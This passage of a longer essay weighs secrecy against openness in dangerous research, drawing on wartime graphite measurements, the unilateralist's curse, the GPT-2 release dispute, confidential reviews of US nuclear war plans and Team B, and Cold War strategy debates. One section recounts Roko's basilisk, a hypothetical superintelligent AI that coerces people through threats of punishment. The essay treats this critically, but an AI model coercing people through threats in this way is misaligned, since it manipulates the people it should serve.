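Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen used the purest graphite that Germany made in large quantities to measure how likely a carbon nucleus is to absorb a passing neutron. Their result was 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1, where a higher number means absorption is more likely. A colleague had calculated that a chain reaction could not work above 7.8, and Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable unless Germany enriched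 its uranium. Modern calculations give about 3.15 millibarns for pure carbon.

Park and colleagues accept that Bothe's figure for carbon was wrong but argue that his practical conclusion was right. His graphite contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. That was more boron than in any graphite Fermi's group considered. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron a few months later. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Germany also needed coke, the raw material for graphite, to make steel, and was desperately short of it. The Americans eventually succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and could give their order the highest wartime priority.

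Fermi's secret was also less valuable than it seemed. His 1940 figure was 3.0 millibarns, but Park and colleagues think he got so close to the truth by luck, through errors that made impure commercial graphite look better than it was. A repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German project, had already predicted 3.0 in 1939, so publication would have supported a German guess rather than given the Germans a new idea. It could still have mattered, because Fermi's result would have given Bothe good reason to suspect his sample a year before the army lost interest, although he would still have had no better graphite.

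German secrecy also did some of the damage. The army distributed the physicists' reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. Park and colleagues calculate that with Hanle's result, and a better figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, Bothe could have reached 5.0, almost the same as the Manhattan Project's 4.9. The graphite case therefore gives some support to both sides, because secrecy may have kept a useful number from Germany but also apparently kept a useful correction from Bothe.

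The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing nuclear physics papers and concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start one. Historians doubt that the letter was decisive. In The New York Review of Books, a 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb calls the letter's effect unclear, because Soviet spies had also obtained a secret British report that a bomb was feasible. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that this report reached Moscow in October 1941 but that nobody acted on it at first, because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a project in September 1942.

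An openly published paper helped the Soviet physicists too. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, published a method for calculating how much material an explosive chain reaction needs, after wondering whether he should. Holloway says that two Soviet physicists relied on it for their own estimate of ten kilograms. They would probably have found a method eventually, since physicists in several countries were working on the same questions. Silence could only have delayed them, but a delay was worth a great deal in 1940. Bernstein points out that the information needed to make a bomb has long been in circulation, and that the right kind of uranium or plutonium is much harder to get.

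### One person who disagrees

In 1939 a single laboratory could end the secrecy for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations of this kind, in which several people can each take an action that affects everybody. All of them want the common good, but each acts on his own judgment. The person most optimistic about the action then decides for the group, so the group acts more often than it should. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

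Suppose that ten people know something too dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that all ten stay quiet is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them publishes. A larger group is more likely to include someone who makes this mistake, just as a larger group of independent reviewers is more likely to include someone who notices a flaw in a plan.

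The reverse of the curse occurs when each person has a veto. Suppose the ten people have found a flaw in a safety plan, and outsiders need to know about it. Each person has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it is too dangerous to publish. One objection is enough to stop publication, so the flaw stays hidden about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution. A research group that requires everyone to agree before it publishes a paper has the same problem, and outsiders will not know what they have missed.

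| Rule for ten people, each wrong 5% of the time | A harmful secret gets out | A useful finding stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can publish | 40% | almost never |
| Any one person can veto | almost never | 40% |
| Publication needs six votes | about 3 in a million | about 6 in 100,000 |

Voting looks almost perfect in the table only because the ten people have no shared blind spot.

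Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people hold back from acting alone. They can discuss the evidence, take a vote or defer to an institution. People who cannot communicate can still ask themselves why nobody else has acted. In one version of the model, with four people, each should act only if the benefit looks large, because a small apparent benefit is likely to be an estimation error. People who lose the vote can keep their opinions, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". This preserves disagreement within the group but does not help an outsider who never hears of it.

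One objection is that people who defied their peers have done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history. Most of the people who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it wrong, so a vote among them would have stopped Ellsberg. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a fair vote might include outsiders, and that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical response, emphasizes their admission about history.

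The model assumes that everyone wants what is best for everybody. That assumption is reasonable for ten scientists with a dangerous virus, but much less so for officials whose careers depend on a failing war. When insiders have selfish reasons to keep quiet, their agreement is poor evidence that silence is right.

Joliot does not fit the model neatly either, since he was thinking partly about priority and funding. It is also hard to say whether he was wrong to publish, because his group's paper prompted official research in Britain as well as Germany. In 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible, and Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Roosevelt authorised further work after hearing about the report.

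### Attackers and defenders

Deciding whether a piece of knowledge is too dangerous to publish requires some idea of who would use it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed a test after a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and then publish. They said attackers would build such models anyway and defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University made their own version and released it to show how easy this was.

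Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication would help attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have made the discovery themselves or if they lack the skill to use it. Publication therefore most helps attackers who can apply a result but could not have found it. For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how many people will look for a remedy after publication, whether an effective one exists, and how much it would cost to put in place everywhere.

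Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher deciding whether to publish should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. They reject the excuse, which researchers often give, that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Joliot's group had reasoned this way about its competitors, and each laboratory that does so gives the others a reason to hurry.

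Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because a programmer can often write a repair within weeks and computers can install it automatically. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and owners had no simple remedy except to replace the whole system. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have been worse still, because a better centrifuge design would have helped a country build bombs without helping anyone defend against them.

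Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research often resembled these harder cases, because misuse of AI tends to exploit ordinary social habits. They described criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The imitation exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can fix. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it widely could mean monitoring private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade detection. They therefore tentatively concluded that openness protects people less in AI than in computer security, and that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

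They were writing about deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of openness, including the chance to hold laboratories to account. Their test gives a different answer for errors in safety reasoning. If a company publishes a mistaken argument that its model is safe, an outsider can point out the mistake and the company can correct it. A criminal usually learns little from such an argument, unless it includes exact details of how the safeguards work, which may also show how to get around them. A company could remove those details and publish the rest.

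### Lewis's reply to the case for openness

Gregory Lewis, who works on biological risks, made the most direct reply to Kantrowitz's argument. He agreed that secrecy has costs but thought that listing them does little to show how much secrecy is best. He compared the question to that of how many psychiatric patients to detain. Most people value personal freedom and can easily imagine how detention might go wrong, but they can't tell from this whether current policy detains too many patients or too few.

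Lewis thought the important question was whether the damage from secrecy grows with time. If it does, a secret organisation should eventually open up or shut down, but if the damage stays roughly constant, secrecy may be justified indefinitely. He saw no obvious decline at agencies such as the NSA, so he thought that people who believe in steady decay should have to show it. He admitted that other causes, such as bigger budgets, could have hidden a decline. There is little evidence on either side because the records that might answer the question are mostly secret.

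Lewis also gave examples of secrecy that had worked. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking codes, years before outside researchers did. This is a fair answer to Kantrowitz's suggestion that secret programmes miss what open ones find, though one success does not show how often the agency missed something. His other main example was the discretion of Szilard and his colleagues, which he thought had plausibly given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead. The evidence from Park and colleagues makes that harder to believe for graphite.

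The most useful part of his reply is the proposal to disclose information in whatever way helps good actors most compared with bad ones. Often this means publishing it, because nobody wants to misuse it or the people who would misuse it already know it. In other cases it means telling only people who can put it to good use. Security researchers do this when they warn a software company about a flaw before telling the public, and Weisskopf's plan would have done it for fission. Selective disclosure can bring in more critics than secrecy while helping fewer enemies than publication. But somebody has to choose who counts as a good actor, and a person who wants to hide a mistake may choose readers who are unlikely to find it.

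### The ban on Roko's basilisk

LessWrong is a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, started in 2009. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested in a post that a future superintelligent AI, even a well-meaning one, might punish people who had known that it could exist but had not helped to create it, because fear of the punishment would make people help now. Someone who had never heard the argument would have nothing to fear, so reading it was supposedly dangerous. People later called the idea "Roko's basilisk", after a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, rebuked Roko in public and banned discussion of the subject on the site for about five years.

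The basilisk was an unusual supposed infohazard because it would harm only the people who learned of it. Some people use "infohazard" only for ideas of this kind, which Convergence Analysis considers a mistake. The basilisk was probably not an infohazard in Bostrom's sense, because his definition covers only true information and the argument for the basilisk has serious flaws. Once the AI existed, punishing people could not change what they had already done. A person who ignored such threats would also give the AI no reason to make them.

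Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that he had never thought Roko's argument was correct. He had worried that a similar argument might work, and he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading such ideas. Deleting the post would have done very little harm if the ban had not made the idea famous. In 2014 an article in *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and many people heard of it only because of the attempt to suppress it. Bostrom had this attention hazard in mind when he warned against clumsy suppression. The ban also suggested to anxious readers that the argument must be strong, since the site's founder had gone to such lengths to hide it.

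The ban also covered rebuttals. Critics could explain the argument's flaws elsewhere, but not on the site where the most worried readers were likely to look and many of the people best able to answer it already wrote. Breit's committee had withheld measurements while letting a small circle of physicists keep checking them, whereas Yudkowsky withheld an argument, which people can correct only by discussing it. He could have deleted Roko's post and put a short rebuttal in its place.

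## The case for confidential review by outside experts

Breit's committee kept fission papers out of the journals but let a limited number of physicists keep reading them, so that someone could still catch mistakes. Confidential review would make this a general practice, as a middle course between openness and secrecy. An organisation keeps its dangerous material secret but lets independent experts examine it, and they may publish only part of what they learn. If this works, it answers much of Kantrowitz's complaint without helping an enemy. American officials tried versions of it several times during the Cold War, with mixed results.

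### Criticism among people with clearances

*Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, a 2018 LessWrong essay, argues for more criticism behind closed doors. Its main example is Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that ran the long-range bombers and, later, missiles. The essay accepts that Soviet spies were a real danger and that dividing up secrets limits what one spy can steal, but objects that the government also kept information from the people who had to make the plans. Under Truman, most senior officials did not know how many nuclear weapons the country had. In the 1950s, RAND analysts found problems with SAC's plans to attack Soviet forces, but SAC felt free to dismiss their work because it had intelligence it did not share with them.

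The essay draws two rules from this history. The first is that people with good ideas should press them inside their secure community, because ideas that nobody may criticise are likely to be bad. If a bioweapon has become easier to make, for example, experts should not discuss it in public, but they still need to discuss it somewhere. The second is to define clearly what is secret. A vague taboo stops useful conversation as well as harmful conversation, and groups can exploit it to gain an advantage over their rivals or to hide corruption. The essay also objects to the government's use of separate compartments for each service and agency, which led several organisations to plan the same war separately. It favours dividing the work into smaller objectives instead.

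These rules would have helped Truman's officials, but their absence explains less about the end of the 1950s. By then Eisenhower had learned that SAC's plans were excessive, yet the essay reports that he still commissioned no study of the lasting environmental effects. People in a secure community can hear a good criticism and do nothing about it. Eisenhower did send his science adviser to look at the war plan.

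### Kistiakowsky's visit to Omaha

A full attack under SIOP-62, the first integrated nuclear war plan, would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"* (2004). In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that such an attack would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.6 million in Poland. The government had only recently released the document containing these estimates when Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) described it.

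The review began because Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, suspected that the Air Force would use the plan to claim a larger share of the nuclear forces. George Rathjens, who worked for Kistiakowsky, described the review in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986*. As he understood it, Burke arranged the visit through Kistiakowsky and the president's naval aide, and Eisenhower then gave Kistiakowsky written instructions to inspect the plan. Kistiakowsky took Rathjens and Herbert Scoville of the CIA with him, so all three reviewers worked for the government but outside the Air Force.

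General Power, who commanded both SAC and the planning staff, did not want the reviewers there. SAC was known for turning visitors away for lacking the right clearance. Wyrick (2016), in *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine*, says that Eisenhower therefore gave Kistiakowsky a letter granting him about as much authority as the secretary of defence. Power still failed to meet the party at the airport, blocked Kistiakowsky's access and avoided him. The reviewers got three days of briefings in early November 1960, after Rathjens had made a shorter visit alone.

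The planners had told the reviewers that the plan was objective and relied heavily on computers. *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* reports instead that so many steps depended on judgment that the computer calculations were "of very secondary importance". The staff worked out two very important parts of the plan by machine and then redid them by judgment, so they were not really using the machine's answers. The reviewers also saw a danger in later plans for the smaller force that might survive a surprise attack. An inefficient method would make that force look too weak, and the Air Force could present the result as "evidence" that it needed more weapons.

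Rathjens explained how the plan came to assign so many weapons to the same places. For many of the targets, the staff in Omaha wanted a 97% chance of destruction, while any one weapon might have a 50, 60 or 70% chance of getting through. Suppose the chance is 60% and every weapon that arrives destroys its target. The chance that at least one of *n* weapons arrives is 1 − 0.4ⁿ, which is 60% for one weapon, 84% for two, 94% for three and 97% for four. Raising the required chance from 75% to 97% therefore doubles the number of weapons needed from two to four. About four times in five, at least two of the four would get through, and the second would hit a target that the first had already destroyed.

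A higher standard therefore produced a larger "requirement" for bombs, which suited the service that owned most of them. The planners' instructions called for a "minimum number" of targets. According to Wyrick, the Navy's officers took this to mean just enough targets to achieve the plan's purpose. SAC's intelligence chief told the staff it meant a number they could not go below, with no upper limit.

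At the end of one visit, Rathjens asked for an atlas, picked a Soviet city that looked to him like Hiroshima, and asked what the plan would do to it. By his account, the plan assigned it one weapon of about four and a half megatons, some three hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and three more of over a megaton each. Rathjens was speaking from memory twenty-six years later, and the documents released by the National Security Archive give a smaller figure for a city like Nagasaki: three 80-kiloton weapons, together about eleven times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

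The review had almost no immediate effect. Kistiakowsky himself advised Eisenhower to put the plan into operation as the best that could be expected in the circumstances, and to revise the instructions and methods before the next one. On 1 and 2 December the defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs and the senior commanders met in Omaha to consider the plan. Burke's *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers* records that they approved it on the strength of Power's presentation, without studying the plan, and that the target list would not be available for several days. Burke considered the approval justified because naval officers had worked on the plan, but he listed many things that needed fixing.

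Eisenhower told his naval aide that the plan "frightened the devil out of me", but let it go ahead. Rathjens had expected SAC to have a new commander within a week, and could not understand why the president did nothing. One possible reason is that Eisenhower was about to leave office. Another, suggested by Wyrick, is that Eisenhower did not believe a nuclear war could stay limited and wanted an all-or-nothing plan to deter one. If so, the reviewers had told him about a feature of the plan that he partly wanted.

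McNamara was more receptive when he became defence secretary in 1961, and the next plan gave the president five options. Burr's *The Creation of SIOP-62* quotes an insider who called them "five choices for massive retaliation", and finds that the structure of the attack options did not change fundamentally until the late 1970s. The government therefore took almost two decades to deal with the largest of the serious faults that the reviewers had found within days.

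### Four scientists and the Vietnam War

The study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam began without a government request. The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* traces it to a remark that physicist Freeman Dyson overheard in spring 1966, when a senior Pentagon official who had President Johnson's ear suggested that the United States could "toss in a nuke from time to time" so that the enemy would never know what to expect. Dyson belonged to JASON, a group of leading scientists who worked on Pentagon problems for two months each summer. He and three other members, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, were appalled and decided to study the idea properly. Other officials recalled repeated talk that year of using nuclear weapons to block the mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos.

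Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, evaluated the military consequences of using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for an enemy's cities. They had access to classified work, and the Nautilus Institute's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in 1966* notes that they cited studies done that year by the Sandia Corporation, a weapons laboratory. They assumed that the war would stay within the region, and considered what American bombs could do, then what would happen if the other side obtained similar weapons from the Soviet Union and used them on American forces. Their examples of American targets included the helicopter park at An Khe and the harbour at Da Nang.

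The study, dated March 1967, concluded that using nuclear weapons would offer "no military advantage commensurate with its political cost" (quoted in Kucia, *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*). It judged that the political effects of using them first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic" (extracted in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*). The four scientists said that American public opinion was beyond the scope of their paper, but they thought it safe to assume that nuclear use would be extremely divisive.

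It's hard to say what the study changed. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but it had plenty of other reasons not to. The study evidently did not end the military's interest in the idea. According to 19FortyFive, military planners secretly prepared in 1968 for the possible use of nuclear weapons around the besieged base at Khe Sanh, and Johnson cancelled the work when he found out.

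The four had also made up their minds before they started, at least about the remark. Their conclusion still deserves more weight than that suggests, because it depends on an argument others can check. American troops were concentrated in a few large bases and ports, which made them good targets for the same kind of weapon. A general who disagreed could have answered that point, and a newspaper columnist could have too if the study had been public. The study was not made public until 2003, almost thirty years after the war ended.

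### Team B

In 1976 a group of outsiders got the kind of access that critics of secrecy usually ask for, and reached a worse conclusion than the official one. Each year the American intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members included Edward Teller, thought the estimates understated Soviet progress. In 1975 it proposed that outside experts examine the same data to see whether they reached a different view. William Colby, the director of the CIA, put the board off. His successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The Los Angeles Times (1993) points out that President Ford was then facing a strong challenge from the right of his party.

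The outsiders became known as Team B, although there were three teams. Two studied technical questions about Soviet weapons, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet goals. Members of the advisory board helped choose the teams. All three could examine the data available to the government's analysts.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) gives the fullest contemporary account. The committee found that the technical teams and the agencies' specialists had listened to each other, and that the outsiders had clearly made a constructive contribution. The team on Soviet objectives, however, represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", and the committee thought that the choice of its members had predetermined the outcome. That team spent much of its effort attacking old estimates,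 although the advisory board and the director of the CIA had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one. The agencies made things worse by sending relatively junior analysts to debate well-known and articulate opponents.

Pipes's team argued that the Soviet Union wanted superiority and was building forces to fight and win a nuclear war. After the government had declassified most of the records, Garthoff judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong, and that on several important points it had "corrected" estimates that did not need correcting. His assessment, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, is a chapter in the CIA's own history of its work on the Soviet Union. Pavel Podvig argued in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that even a theoretical Soviet ability to destroy American missiles in a first strike would probably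 have brought no tangible political gains, because the outcome of an attack was so uncertain and the remaining American forces so formidable.

Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of Team B's report and says that some of the faults Team B found, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation, persist in American assessments of other countries. An analyst can accept that criticism of the method and still reject Team B's conclusions about the Soviet Union.

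The press said that Team B had turned the official estimate around by 180 degrees, but the Senate committee called this incorrect. Team B had more influence on politicians than on the estimate. Senator Moynihan, who sat on the committee and later led the commission on secrecy, wrote in 1978 that Team B's view had gone from heresy to respectability in Washington, if not orthodoxy. That view was mistaken, so its acceptance doesn't show that the review succeeded, although acceptance is usually treated as a sign of success.

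Moynihan defended the selection of Team B's members. The team was meant to find out why past estimates had gone wrong, so he thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with them. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. This is a good argument, and Mill would have agreed that objections should come from people who believe them. But it only justifies using Team B to criticize the estimates, not trusting it to decide who was right. Someone with the same access and equal confidence also needed to challenge Team B's reasoning, and the agencies' junior analysts were badly placed to do it.

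### What makes a confidential review work

Access and competence were not the main problem in any of these cases. Kistiakowsky had helped to build the first atomic bomb, and Pipes knew a great deal about Russia. Whether a review was useful, useless or harmful depended mostly on who else took part, whom the reviewers answered to and what happened to their findings.

Reviewers need to differ from each other as well as from the people they review. Ten more experts who agreed with Pipes would have shared his blind spots, so the committee recommended that future panels be "broadly representative". Reviews also benefit from more people and more time. In 1954 Eisenhower appointed a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study how technology could improve American defences. According to the National Security Archive, forty-two outside experts met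 307 times in about six months. Three men with a few days in Omaha could notice that the plan was excessive, but they could hardly work through its logic, which their memorandum called "not wholly clear".

Reviewers also have to be free to report bad news. Kistiakowsky answered to the president, and Power could not damage his career. Wyrick quotes him as calling the computer procedures "sheer bull" and complaining of weapons that would "kill 4 and 5 times over somebody who is already dead". But his memorandum was fairly polite, and someone who read only that could easily have missed how bad he thought the plan was. JASON's four authors were freer in one respect, because they chose their own question and no client had told them what to leave out.

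The person who receives the findings must be able and willing to act on them. Eisenhower had the authority to change the plan but only a few weeks left in office. McNamara had the time and the will, but got only part of what he wanted from a staff that preferred its old methods. The JASON study had no particular decision to inform, which is one reason its effects are so hard to trace.

Finally, the public should be able to see some trace of the review. As far as Burr knows, the press did not mention the SIOP by name until December 1973, so for thirteen years no outsider could ask what had happened to Kistiakowsky's criticisms. In the State Department's published version of his memorandum, censors have removed three of his four reasons for revising the planners' instructions. The Senate committee did much better with Team B. It wrote a classified report, showed it to several of the people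 it criticised, rechecked the record and accepted some of their comments. It then published a summary of its findings, with separate statements from three senators who disagreed with it or with each other.

One of those senators, Malcolm Wallop, who sympathised with Team B, criticised the committee for examining both teams' procedures but declining to judge which team was right about the Soviet Union. He argued that nobody can assess the quality of opposing arguments without looking at their substance. The committee's summary had this limitation, as does any public summary that describes how a review was done but leaves out what the reviewers thought of the claim itself.

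### Choosing friendly reviewers and ignoring hostile ones

An organisation under review can defeat the purpose of confidential review by choosing reviewers who will approve of its work. When the target planners proposed to test their plan in a war game, a simulated war against an opponent, Burke wrote that this "smacks of their inspecting themselves". He wanted a group in Washington to run the game under the Joint Chiefs. Letting critics choose the reviewers can be just as bad, as happened with Team B. The advisory board already believed that the estimates were too mild, and it helped to pick a team that agreed.

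Control over access can serve the same purpose. Rathjens once visited Omaha with a committee deciding whether the country needed a new bomber, the B-70. Power wanted to show the committee satellite photographs of what he said were future Soviet missile sites. Only two members had the clearance, and clearing the others normally required approval from Washington, but Power cleared them all himself. The photographs showed roads and railway spurs in remote places, and the visitors saw no proof of the missiles he described. Power could waive the rules when he thought the secrets would help his case, and strictly enforcing them for a few months would have kept the same people out.

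Power also used secrecy to stop a review that had gone ahead without him. In August 1961 the Navy sent his staff the results of its own war game of SIOP-62. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) says that Power considered the game's assumptions unrealistic and complained that civilian organisations had taken part and might have compromised the plan. He stopped his staff's own war games between opposing teams, had the information destroyed and asked the Joint Chiefs to make other commands stop any games that involved SAC's forces. The Navy was confident that no secrets had leaked. The Joint Chiefs let commanders go on testing the parts of the plan that concerned them, but barred civilian contractors from games of current war plans.

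There may have been a real security worry in this, but nobody outside could tell how large it was, so the organisation under review should not have the final say on who can be trusted to review it. A body above it could appoint the panel, taking some names from the organisation and some from its critics, and could settle disputes over access. These steps would not have been enough in 1960, when the president himself sent the reviewers and Power carried on much as before. Power would also have had to answer each criticism in writing by a deadline.

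A panel reviewing secret material can still publish who chose its members, what kinds of evidence it asked for and did not get, whether it agrees with the main conclusion, and which of its recommendations the organisation rejected. Outside readers of METR's reviews of AI companies need the same information because they cannot see the withheld evidence. Publishing these facts about a review of the US nuclear war plan would not have revealed the targets to Soviet planners, and it would have let Congress ask General Power why the plan assigned four bombs to a city the size of Hiroshima.

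## The case that secrecy was not the main problem

General Power's targets were secret, but strategists published many of their main arguments about nuclear deterrence in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and able, hostile critics answered them in print. If faults in those arguments lasted anyway, secrecy can't be the whole explanation. On this view, the comparison with AI safety starts from a false premise, because both fields have had plenty of outside criticism and the problem is how their members responded to it.

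### Nuclear theory in print

Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, published *The Delicate Balance of Terror* in Foreign Affairs (1959). He argued that a country needed forces that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, because owning nuclear weapons was not enough to deter an attack. The article grew out of secret RAND studies of how easily an enemy could destroy American bombers on the ground, but it left out the secret figures. Herman Kahn, also of RAND, spent more than 600 pages of *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) on how a country might fight a nuclear war and recover from it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained threats as a kind of bargaining, in which a government may gain by limiting its own freedom to back down.

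The public sometimes got nearly everything. *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War* (Brodie, 1957), which Brodie gave to a Canadian air force journal five years after his top-secret lecture on the hydrogen bomb, was "practically identical" to a RAND research memorandum. The main difference was that it omitted some footnotes.

### What the critics could reach

Patrick Blackett, whose group had corrected the depth charges, attacked Wohlstetter's thesis in the magazine *Encounter* in 1961. He thought the balance was much steadier than Wohlstetter claimed, because an attacker would need far more weapons than the defender and would have to stake everything on an untried plan. Blackett could argue this from general knowledge of weapons and war, but Wohlstetter's case depended on facts that Blackett could not check, such as how accurate Soviet missiles were and how quickly American bombers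 could take off.

Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist at the University of Michigan, objected in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategists gave probabilities to events that had never happened, so no one could check the figures against a record. He also thought strategists learned from their methods to leave conscience out of their calculations. Neither objection depends on secret figures. Schelling reviewed the book in an economics journal. Philip Green, a political scientist, argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that deterrence theorists presented political choices as technical findings. He could criticize Kahn's reasoning about recovery from a war in detail because Kahn had published it, but he could not compare Kahn's inputs with the classified data.

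All three critics could read the theory but not the war plan. Schelling wrote about restraint and bargaining, while the first SIOP provided for an all-out attack. A critic could have refuted Schelling's entire book without addressing that plan. Secrecy may therefore have directed criticism toward the theory more than it protected the theory from criticism.

### Bull's defence and Brodie's confession

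The best-known defence of the strategists is *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (Bull, 1968), by Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations. Bull observed that critics had questioned the strategists' methods, their usefulness and "even their integrity of purpose". He thought some of the attacks too scurrilous to answer, but he took seriously the charges that strategists ignored morality, took military force for granted, made unrealistic assumptions about how governments behave and presented guesswork as science.

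Bull replied that the critics often disliked the strategists' moral judgments rather than the lack of them. He also thought formal game theory had contributed little to the strategists' conclusions, so criticizing it did not undermine most of their work. He accepted that strategic thinking was speculative.

Brodie blamed his own profession's mistakes on narrow training in *Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?* (1971), written with the Vietnam War in mind. Many strategists had come from economics, mathematics or engineering. They were good at comparing the costs of two bombers, but knew too little history and politics to judge whether a war was worth fighting.

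Neither man made secrecy the main fault. Brodie's silence on the point is some evidence that it wasn't, because he had done both classified and unclassified work and was willing to criticize his colleagues. Still, people who have had access to secrets may not notice what others lose without it. A historian outside RAND could hardly make up for an economist's ignorance if the economist's report was classified.

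### The missile-defence debate of 1969

In 1969 experts argued in Congress, in newspapers and even in an engineering magazine about a secret weapons programme. IEEE Spectrum (1969) published arguments against the system by George Rathjens, who had gone to Omaha with Kistiakowsky, and arguments for it by the strategist Donald Brennan. Robert Machol, who soon became involved himself, later called the debate "salutary" in *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, partly because nobody had fully explored the technical arguments in public before.

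In *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, the biochemist Paul Doty (1972) describes the start of the dispute over antiballistic missiles (ABMs), which would shoot down incoming missiles. In January 1967 President Johnson met every past and present presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director. He asked whether a nationwide defence against Soviet missiles would work, and they all said no. That September McNamara announced a lighter system, Sentinel, against a hypothetical Chinese attack. According to Doty, the government never made its reasons public. Most people took notice only when the Army began acquiring land for missile sites near their cities.

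In March 1969 President Nixon reorganized much the same equipment into the Safeguard system, now meant mainly to protect America's Minuteman missiles in their underground silos. The Senate let it go ahead that August, by 51 to 50 in the decisive vote.

Wohlstetter calculated that only 5% of the Minuteman force would survive a Soviet first strike in the mid-1970s. Rathjens, by then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calculated that 25% would. Doty thought either calculation required only high-school mathematics, and that the two men would have agreed if they had made the same assumptions.

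A simplified version shows how much it can matter whether the attacker is assumed to be able to replace missiles that fail. The administration suggested that the Soviet Union might have 420 large SS-9 missiles with three warheads each, or 1,260 warheads against 1,000 silos. Suppose that 80% of the warheads work and that a working warhead has a 95% chance of destroying its silo. If the attacker fixes every target in advance, 260 silos get two warheads, 740 get one, and about 19% of the silos survive. If the attacker can see which missiles fail and immediately replace them, the 1,008 working warheads can hit every silo, and only 5% survive.

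Opponents of Safeguard said that Wohlstetter's result depended on this tactic, called reprogramming, and that no Soviet planner could rely on it. Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, who sided with Wohlstetter, replied that he had reached nearly the same figure without it by assuming that each missile carried more but smaller warheads.

Outsiders could follow the arithmetic but could not settle which inputs were right. In a letter that the Congressional Record reprinted in *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (1971), Rathjens attributed the disagreement to different readings of intelligence and different guesses about Soviet forces six years ahead. Secrecy also made it harder for the government to defend its position. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) quotes a letter from the secretary of the Army, who complained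 that it was hard to answer Sentinel's critics without disclosing secrets and proposed helping friendly scientists outside the government write articles instead.

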